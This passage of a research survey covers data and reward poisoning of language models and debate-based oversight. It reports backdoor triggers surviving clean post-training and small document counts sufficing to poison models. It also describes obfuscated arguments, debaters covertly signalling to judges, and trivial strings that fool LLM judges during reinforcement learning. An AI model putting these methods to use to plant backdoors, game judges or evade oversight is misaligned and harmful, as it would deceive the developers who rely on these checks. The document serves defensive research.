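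Even adding clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small open model on examples of reward hacking that all came with an unusual instruction. The model gave misaligned responses 7 per cent of the time, about the same as before training, so an auditor who tested the poisoned data alone would have found it nearly harmless. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, so that only 20 per cent were poisoned, the rate rose to 16 per cent with the instruction and didn't change without it. They suggest that the poisoned data alone doesn't show whether the bad behaviour goes with the task or with the instruction, and the model tends to associate it with the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out that association, which leaves the instruction as the trigger.

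In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, and the backdoor survived clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The backdoor worked better when the planted text stated the rule linking trigger and command in ordinary prose than when it showed an agent obeying the rule, so the attacker didn't need to know what the developer's agent transcripts would look like. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 92 per cent of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce that figure.

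These results undermine attacker models that treat each stage separately. Suppose the fine-tuning team accepts a model if a known attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, and the reinforcement learning team checks that its own data are clean. Zhang's models would pass both checks. Testing for rare behaviour is also difficult. A test on 500 prompts that finds no malicious calls is compatible with a true rate of 0.6 per cent, three times the highest rate that Zhang measured before amplification. Sanderson and colleagues had considered attackers at several stages, but here an attacker at a single stage was enough, because later training on clean data amplified the malicious behaviour.

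The attacker model therefore has to cover the sequence of training stages, including what later stages will reward and what a model can reach while they run. The developer should also repeat the tests on the finished model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses a suitable design. It measures a released model's backdoor after the developer's clean fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, and assumes an attacker with no access to the developer's data.

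### The access that attackers can do without

Several kinds of access that earlier research took for granted have turned out to be unnecessary, at least in the laboratory. In each case the attacker relied on something else:

| Access the attacker did without | Who did without it | What the attack relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses that training reinforces | The voter in *LLM Hypnosis* | Prompts that draw out the wanted answer, and unfiltered votes |
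| Corrupting the checker | The contributor in Guo and colleagues' study | Problems that nobody reads |
| Seeing or changing the rewards | The simulator owner in Rathbun and colleagues' study | Control over what follows each action |
| Submitting training data | The page owner in Boisvert and colleagues' study | A teacher that obeys instructions on web pages |
| Changing the reinforcement learning data, reward or code | The fine-tuning poisoner in Zhang's study | A service that the model can reach during training |

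The practitioners are still partly right, because restrictions on access weakened these attacks, sometimes a great deal. The voter without write access almost always failed to change open-ended answers about an invented animal, and the labeller without a reward model got about half the effect. But a developer can't dismiss attackers just because they can't edit the dataset or see the reward. The right-hand column is a better guide to defence, because most of its entries are things the developer can check or control.

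None of these experiments attacked a company's live training process. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a commercial model, but Zhang studied it in an experiment, and most of the other language models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments don't show whether a stranger's votes would get past a large developer's spam filters, whether its staff would notice a contractor's poisoned task, or whether its models can reach unapproved services during training.

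The developer of the weekly-trained assistant could test the voter's attack on its own model. Its staff would open ordinary accounts, vote for a harmless invented fact, and ask the next week's model about it. If the model repeated the fact, the developer would know that its filters had failed and could remove the votes and retrain before anyone tried the same attack with a drug company's product.

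## How to measure an attacker's budget

To run that test, the developer has to decide how many accounts its staff should open and what unit to report the result in. The choice of unit can change the conclusion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, the attacker poisons 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents. The percentage sounds very small, but 500,000 documents sounds like a lot for someone posting on websites.

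Besides shares and numbers of items, researchers state budgets as the total size of the changes, as money, or as a number of tries.

### Share of the data

Early experiments on poisoning preference data mostly measured the attacker's budget as a share of the dataset. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned comparisons equal to 1–5 per cent of the original dataset and got language models to write favourably or unfavourably about a chosen subject. In their most severe case, Wu and colleagues attacked reward models successfully every time by poisoning 0.3 per cent of the data. *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models weren't inherently more resistant to poisoning.

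The work these attacks would take is hard to judge from percentages. On a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, about the size of the one that RankPoison attacked, 0.3 per cent is roughly 1,000 labels and 5 per cent is 16,500. If each person labels 1,000 pairs, one dishonest labeller could supply the 1,000 labels, but 16,500 would take 16 or 17 people working together.

The share of labels changed also doesn't show where the attacker concentrates the bad labels. If 500 of the 330,000 comparisons concern a particular drug, an attacker who reverses the labels on 250 of those changes only 0.08 per cent of all the labels, but the comparisons about the drug no longer train the reward model to prefer the honest answers.

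Later theory gives some support to measuring an attacker's budget as a share of the preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues about attackers who add comparisons to a dataset collected before training. The number of poisoned comparisons such an attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

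### Number of documents

For pretraining, researchers also used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main experiments, larger models trained on more text, following the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

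The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable effect, and every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents finished with a rise of more than 200.

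The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table gives their share of the training data at each size, and the number of such documents an attacker would need to make up 0.1 per cent of it, the budget used in an earlier pretraining study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
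| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

An attacker model that assumes 0.1 per cent therefore makes the attack on the largest model look about 600 times harder than it was. A developer could also make a false promise by testing a small model and reporting the result as a percentage. The attack on the 600-million-parameter model failed with 100 documents, which were 0.0014 per cent of the data. If the developer concluded that its method withstands any attacker with that share, it would be promising protection against about 2,170 documents on the 13-billion-parameter model, where 250 were enough for the attack to succeed.

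Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

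The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on when they appear in training. In experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German on a trigger, the attack needed more poisoned examples when more of them were packed into each training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

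### Why 250 isn't a universal number

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't check whether it would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this for a harder goal, getting an agent to run an attacker's command. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs across three model sizes.

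But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the agent study's about 200, so the agent study's 250 documents held only about an eighth as much text as the same number of Souly and colleagues'. The agent study's run with 2,500 documents is a closer match, at roughly 500,000 tokens. In that run, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts with the trigger. It did so on none of the same tasks without the trigger.

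The agent study doesn't show a constant number either. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the results were as follows:

| Parameters | Share of training text | Prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number nor the share predicts this order, but chance could explain much of the difference because each row is a single training run. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter experiment three times with 0.1 per cent poison, the results ranged from 3.8 to 20 per cent.

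The main experiments are more informative about model size, because all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 per cent for the middle one and 93 per cent for the largest. The same budget produced a much stronger attack on a larger model. A paper that measures the budget in documents therefore also needs to report their length, the planted behaviour and the size of the model.

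### Total change to the rewards

Counting items works badly when an attacker can make each change as small or as large as they like. Someone who has broken into the server that computes rewards might lower thousands of them slightly. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, measure this attacker's cost by adding up the changes:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|r_{h,t} - \hat r_{h,t}\right|$$

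Here $r_{h,t}$ is the true reward at step $h$ of episode $t$, and $\hat r_{h,t}$ is what the attacker reports to the learner. There are $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each.

The setting is a linear Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. In a linear one, a list of features describes each combination of state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The probability of moving to each next state is also a linear function of the features.

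Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow a target policy in nearly every episode, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $T$. The average cost per episode then falls towards zero. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time.

A task can be tested for attackability by searching for false reward weights that leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged. Under these weights, the target action must also beat every alternative by some margin $\epsilon$ in every state that the target policy visits. The task is attackable exactly when the largest possible $\epsilon$ is above zero. The attacker then uses its budget only when the learner takes an action other than the target, which a no-regret learner does less and less often.

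Suppose a learner chooses between a short, a medium and a long answer, and assumes that the reward is a linear function of length. The long answer is the best, but the attacker wants the learner to choose the short one.

| Answer | True reward | Reported reward | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Long | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the learner tries each of the other two answers about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ rounds, the attacker uses a budget of 60 over 10,000 rounds and 600 over a million. The average per round falls from 0.006 to 0.0006.

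The same attacker can't make the learner prefer the medium answer on a small budget. A straight line is never highest in the middle, so no false weights can put the medium answer ahead of both others, and its largest possible margin is zero. Against at least one standard learning algorithm, the attacker would have to keep tampering, and the total budget needed would grow in proportion to $T$. The structure of the task can therefore protect a learner that has no defences. If the learner instead kept a separate estimate for each length, the attacker could lower the short and long rewards independently, and a small budget would be enough to make it prefer the medium answer too.

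The theorem assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested an attacker who has to estimate the task, and they tried the method on more complex environments by learning features that made them approximately linear. Environments that the method classed as robust were markedly harder to poison, although the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness in the original, non-linear environments. A language model's reward is unlikely to be a weighted sum of a short, known list of features, so a developer can't yet use this test to certify an assistant as robust.

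The total also doesn't show how the attacker spread the changes. A thousand changes of 0.001 add up to the same total as one change of 1, but an alarm for unusual rewards would probably catch only the large one. Earlier work on small tasks, where a table can list every state, limited the size of each change instead and found a threshold below which the attack was impossible. An attacker model for a reward server should limit both the total and the size of each change. A limit on the total is enough for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, because every reversed vote is a change of the same size.

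### When an attacker with too few labels must fail

Yang, Xu and Lai analyse an attacker who can only reverse labels in a fixed set of comparisons. The developer trains on these with DPO, which uses the comparisons directly. In their simplified setting, each response has a list of features $\psi$, and the policy's log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of them. Reversing label $i$ then adds a fixed vector to the gradient, which determines how training moves the weights:

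$$v_i = o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x_i,y_i) - \psi(x_i,y'_i)\big)$$

The value of $o_i$ is $1$ if the honest label prefers $y_i$ and $-1$ if it prefers $y'_i$, and $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. The vector doesn't depend on the policy's current weights, so the attacker can add up the effects of many reversals in advance.

Training settles where the gradient is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient that the honest labels produce at the attacker's target policy. It measures how hard the honest data pulls the policy away from that target. To make training settle exactly there, the attacker needs a set of reversed labels $F$ whose vectors cancel the pull:

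$$g^\dagger + \sum_{i \in F} v_i = 0$$

The feature lists have length at most 1, so no single reversal can cancel more than $2\beta$ of the pull. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the pull has length 40, that is 200 labels, and an attacker with 199 must fail, whatever they know and however they choose. This is the kind of guarantee that cryptographers want, because it covers every strategy within the budget.

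An attacker with 200 reversals may also fail, because the available vectors may point the wrong way, so the guarantee can't show that an attack will succeed. Deciding whether a suitable set of labels to reverse exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Yang and colleagues designed two search methods and tested them on artificial data and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The method that picks labels one at a time worked better when the labels' vectors were less alike.

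The bound also helps explain why a share is a suitable measure of the attacker's budget for preference labels. Suppose the 200 reversals were out of 10,000 comparisons, and the developer collects the same comparisons again with the same honest answers. If we ignore a term that keeps the weights small, the pull doubles and the minimum number of reversals rises to 400 out of 20,000, which is still 2 per cent.

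A backdoor meets much less of this resistance, which is probably why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant. Honest data almost never contains the trigger, so more of it doesn't add examples of the correct response to the trigger. The extra clean data in their fine-tuning experiments was ordinary instructions and answers, which don't contradict the backdoor. If an attacker instead wants to change the answer to a common question, every honest label on that question works against the attack. So the right unit for the budget can depend on the attacker's goal, even for attackers who tamper with the same dataset.

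The bound has two gaps in practical use. First, it covers only one target policy, but an attacker who wants an assistant to recommend a product would accept many policies. A developer would have to find the one that requires the smallest budget before guaranteeing anything. Second, the effect of a reversed label in a neural network generally depends on the current weights, so the effects of separate reversals can no longer simply be added together.

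### What a price leaves out

Money seems like a natural common unit because an attacker can spend it on accounts, text or computing. Some published prices are very low. A security researcher poisoned a model in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The researcher, Katie Paxton-Fear, used ten training examples to make the model write code with a serious vulnerability, according to Antipov (2026) in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*. The model also did this in subject areas that the examples hadn't covered, and Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

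AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports how much machine time an attack took. One person trained models that behaved normally on every other task tested but inserted potentially malicious code whenever they edited the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

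Both prices cover changing a model the attacker already has. They leave out pretraining, which somebody else paid for, and the researchers' skill. They also leave out persuading anyone to use the result, which may be the hardest part. In July 2026 the security company Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Semgrep also says nobody can reliably detect such backdoors.

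Fast Company Middle East's *You can poison AI datasets for just $60, a new study shows* reported that $60 could influence 0.01 per cent of two important datasets. That covers placing data where a developer might collect it, but not designing poison that works or finding out whether a model trained on it would misbehave.

The agent study allows a rough estimate of those missing costs. Its attacker doesn't have to train a model, but a careful one would want to rehearse the attack by training one. The researchers pretrained each 4-billion-parameter model on 16 processors for four and a half days, or about 1,730 processor-hours, which would cost about $5,200 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. They also had an AI model write about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $15 per million tokens.

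The text for the attack costs $1,500 when the corpus has 100 billion tokens. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the price would still be $1,500 if the attack needs the same number of documents, but $150,000 if it needs the same share of the corpus. Nobody has run the experiment at that scale, so either figure could be wrong.

A document that an attacker writes may not reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studies text posted through public discussion pages and introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating whether that text would survive web crawling and the developer's filters. If only one post in 50 survived, an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to make 12,500 posts. Prices and document counts that leave out these losses make the attack look easier than it is.

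A spending limit is most useful where the developer sets the price. Suppose the assistant that is trained weekly counts one vote a week from each customer who pays $20 a month. A thousand votes a week would cost an attacker $20,000 a month, as long as they can't steal accounts or get refunds. The developer can check that figure against its own records, whereas the cost of computing or of writing text may fall without the developer noticing.

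### One try or thirty-two

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. The agent study's main result is a success rate of 92.7 per cent of prompts for the finished 4-billion-parameter model, where a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

If every attempt were independent and had the same chance $p$ of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

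$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, $p$ would have to be about 8 per cent for 92.7 per cent of prompts to succeed at least once in 32 attempts. That estimate is far below the measured single-attempt rate of 50.9 per cent because prompts differ in vulnerability. Some produced the command on most attempts, while about 7 per cent never did so in 32. If all prompts had been equally vulnerable at 50.9 per cent, practically every one would have succeeded at least once.

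The table makes the same comparison for other versions of the attack, after all stages of training.

| Parameters and trigger | At least once in 32 | Single-attempt rate if prompts were alike | Measured single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

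The calculated rate is always too low when prompts differ, because extra tries are wasted on prompts that have already succeeded. A reader who has only the 32-try figure can therefore treat the calculated rate as a minimum for the average single-attempt rate. Calculating the 32-try figure from a single-attempt rate, as if prompts were alike, gives a maximum for that figure.

The relevant figure depends on whom the attacker wants to reach. A criminal who will take any victim gets a new try every time somebody runs the agent, so even the rare-string attack might be worthwhile. If the attacker needs one particular company's agent to fail on one particular task, the single-attempt rate is more relevant, and it may be close to zero for that task however often the company repeats it. Both figures count commands that the model wrote, not commands that ran. An AI judge examined a sample from the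 file-path attacks and concluded that 98.5 per cent would have run as written.

The number of attempts also matters during training. The anonymous voter gets a new attempt each week, when the developer retrains the assistant. If a campaign had a 5 per cent chance of working each week, and the weeks were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 93 per cent. In practice the weeks wouldn't be independent, because a filter that catches the campaign once will probably catch it again. But a voter who learns from each failure could later do better than 5 per cent. A developer that tests its filters once and reports a 5 per cent attack success rate should also state how many attempts it expects an attacker to get.

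### Units for each channel

The table lists a suggested main unit for the attacker's budget at each place an attacker might work, and the other information a developer should state so that others can convert the budget to other units.

| Where the attacker works | Main unit | What else to state |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text and example answers | Number of poisoned items that survive filtering | Their length, the size of the model, and whether honest data covers the same inputs |
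| Reward channel: votes and preference labels | Share of the labels on the targeted topic | The number of labels, and how many people or accounts supply them |
| Reward channel: numerical scores | Total size of the changes | The largest single change |
| Critique channel | Number of drafts the attacker can submit for grading | What the attacker sees of each grade |
| Optimization channel | Money, working time and the risk of getting caught | The share of machines, if outsiders take part in training |
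| A released model with a backdoor | Success rate per try | The number of tries, and how much prompts differ |

For the policy itself, KL divergence measures how far training has moved it, but none of these other attackers has to pay in nats.

Some attacks fit more than one row. If a labeller plants a trigger that never appears in honest comparisons, the number of poisoned labels may matter more than their share of all labels, as it did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

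## How much computing power to allow a dishonest critic

In the critique channel, an attacker can succeed without altering any data, by producing a misleading argument whose flaws the judge can't find. The relevant budget is then the computing power used to produce the argument. Alignment theorists have studied this budget the way cryptographers would, by setting a limit on what the dishonest side can compute and then trying to prove that no argument produced within that limit will mislead the judge.

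Most of this work concerns debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system, the proposer, gives an answer. A second, the critic, attacks it, and a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) decides who wins. Training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the proposer traces through the function, and the critic disputes a single step of the trace. By the end, the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use.

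The proposer may dishonestly defend a wrong answer, or the critic may dishonestly attack a right one. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to tell, but whether they are depends on what each side can compute.

### Debaters with unlimited power

The early theory put no limit on either debater's computing power. Under that assumption, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little. The proposer writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and the critic points to one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the pointer and checks that gate. For a computation with $s$ gates,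 the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

In cryptography, a guarantee is stronger if it covers a more powerful attacker. Here, the honest side gets the extra power too, and the proof depends on this because it assumes an honest critic that can find any error, however well hidden. A result about unlimited attackers therefore also assumes a very powerful defender.

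### A thousand steps and one flaw

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* shows how debate can fail without that assumption. In the debates they ran between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime can pick a number $X$ and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of the claims must be false, but an honest opponent would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that factoring is much harder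 than testing. They saw no similar way to expose the physics arguments.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. Neither side knows which one. The critic is sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can only report that each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. A judge who checks 10 steps at random will find nothing wrong 99 per cent of the time, and would have to check 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the false step.

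An honest 1,000-step argument looks almost identical to a dishonest one with a hidden flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but a dishonest critic can still insist that there is a flaw somewhere. The judge will therefore accept false arguments if they trust long ones, and reject true arguments if they don't. The attack also takes little computing power, because the dishonest side never has to locate its own flaw.

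Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument if it was short enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws. Later theorists have tried both approaches.

### When the honest side can check every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, took the first. Their dishonest debater still has unlimited computing power, but the honest one must manage with a realistic amount. They consider any problem that a machine can solve in $T$ steps while consulting human judgement on questions of length $l$. For every such problem, they prove that there is a debate which the honest side always wins, at these costs:

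| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | $O(T \log T)$ |
| Judge's time | $O(l \log T)$ |
| Human judgements | $O(1)$ |

The $O$ means the formula leaves out constant factors, so $O(1)$ is a number that doesn't grow with the problem. The proposer writes out all $T$ steps, the critic goes through them and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step argument, the honest critic finds the flaw by checking every step, and the judge makes one check instead of 950.

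The theorem covers only tasks where a patient person could, in principle, verify the whole argument by reading it, and where the debaters can write it all out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument a person could follow may be far too long to write, even when the AI's computation is short. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question.

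Because people disagree with one another, the same paper has a version of the protocol for uncertain judgements. The proposer states the probability that a person would agree with a step, and if the critic disputes the figure, the judge polls people. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly a small shift in human opinion can affect the final answer. Even a "constant" number of human judgements can be large. With $K = 1$ and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A computer-checked version has different constants, and nobody has tried to run a debate this way.

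### Arguments that survive some errors

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement that the critic find the flaw. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic only estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judgement settles it. The proposer earns points in proportion to the critic's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

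In the 1,000-step argument, the critic can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A proposer who can't find the flaw will almost certainly pick a true step, where the critic is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the proposer earns very little.

This makes life harder for honest proposers, because a critic can undermine a true argument by doubting many of its parts a little. The honest proposer is sure of winning only if the argument is stable. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims and $z'$ a corrupted copy in which each answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The errors may be correlated in any way. An argument whose conclusion is $M(z)$ is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$ and every such corruption,

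$$\Pr\big[M(z') \ne M(z)\big] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that a few mistakes are unlikely to change the conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so $\rho = 4$. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps of an argument being correct, $\rho = 1{,}000$, because a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one fails.

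The protocol therefore stops the obfuscated argument from winning, but does little for an honest argument of the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgements. An error in their first definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. Three members of the team found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

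The limit on the dishonest side is relative. Whatever strategy the proposer uses, there is an honest critic that keeps its average undeserved gain below $\eta$, with an amount of work of the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split, $d$ the number of rounds and $n$ the length of the question. Each unit of this work may include running the proposer's own strategy. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the debaters have to divide a long argument gradually. The critic's strategy also depends on the proposer's, and the guarantee holds only on average over questions, so it wouldn't rule out an attacker who succeeds on one rare topic.

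*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both of these weaknesses. The critic can either show that an argument is too sensitive to errors, which makes the proposer lose, or pick a subclaim at random to dispute. If the proposer is defending a false claim, a critic that picks with the right probabilities has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim each round. Over $d$ rounds, the chance of reaching a false statement that a person can judge is at least $1/\rho^d$.

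Suppose there are three rounds, and every claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, with two-thirds in favour. The critic has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie on each attempt, so about 290 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean looking at about 970,000 papers. If only 50 of the 99 papers were in favour, one bad paper could overturn the result, and $\rho$ would rise to 50.

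Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Splitting the 1,000-step argument in half ten times gives $\rho^d = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which is no better than checking every step. Doing substantially better would require either a more stable argument for the same conclusion or further assumptions about human judgement.

### One cheater and no opponent

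Debate also assumes that the two sides are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, think this may be unrealistic and remove the opponent. A single model must convince the judge, and the task must be robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements behind it are wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks.

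They give separate protocols for cheaters with unlimited computing power and for cheaters limited to polynomial time, so comparing the results shows the effect of the limit. Against a limited cheater, the number of human judgements grows only with $1/\varepsilon$, and a fixed number of messages is enough. Against an unlimited cheater, the number of judgements also grows with the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers, and the exchange gets longer as the computation gets deeper. The 1,000-step argument fails the robustness condition because one wrong judgement overturns it.

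Limiting the cheater doesn't always help. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a judge can check work based on confidential data, such as medical records, without learning the data. They state the cheater's limits as a number of queries and a running time, as in concrete security, and prove that for some tasks

$$\alpha + \beta + \omega > 0.36$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the judge rejects a true claim, $\beta$ is the chance that a cheater gets a false one accepted, and $\omega$ is the chance that someone with roughly the judge's resources can recover the secret from the exchange. At least one of these must exceed 12 per cent. The cheater needs no more queries than the honest prover and only somewhat more time, so a developer can't avoid the result by assuming a weaker attacker, because the same limit would rule out the honest prover.

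Adding an opponent doesn't help with privacy either. But the result doesn't apply if whoever supplies the judgements, such as a doctor or a laboratory, signs each one cryptographically. A single model can then prove that it used genuine judgements without revealing them, and the task doesn't need to be robust. The attacker model must then include the signer, whom everyone has to trust, and an assumption that the attacker can't break the cryptography.

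### Winning honestly with another aim

All these theorems assume the attacker has one goal, a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that wins with accurate statements while pursuing something else. In the debates about uncertain judgements, a stated probability only has to be close to the truth, so a debater can use its choice of value within that margin to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while small biases don't affect who wins.

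The weekly-trained assistant's critic could misuse its freedom more simply by making only true objections but always choosing ones that favour a particular drug company. More computing power for the honest side wouldn't prevent this, since there is no lie to find. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and narrows, but does not close, the channel they studied.

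### AI judges that empty answers can fool

The theorems mostly assume that the judge gets simple questions right, or makes errors that average out. But the AI judges that developers use in training make systematic errors that an attacker can exploit with almost no computing power.

A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) to discover that trivial responses can fool an LLM judge, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was producing only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with. The team then tested ten fixed responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges.

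In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for such responses automatically. They used open models' next-word probabilities to find strings that a policy might plausibly produce in training. The table shows how often judges wrongly accepted an answer, except in the last row, which counts failed training runs.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed responses | Nothing about the question, the right answer or the judge | With the most effective response on one set of questions: LLaMA3-70B 80%, Qwen2.5-72B 71%, GPT-4o 29%, Claude 4 4% |
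| Strings from the automatic search, in place of an answer | The next-word probabilities of six open models, which were also the judges | Above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, if any string in a large pool counts |
| The same strings, added to a wrong solution | The same | On average, 58% against the weakest judge, 27.5% against the next, and 23% or less against the others |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only the rewards | Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on one dataset and 3 of 10 on another |

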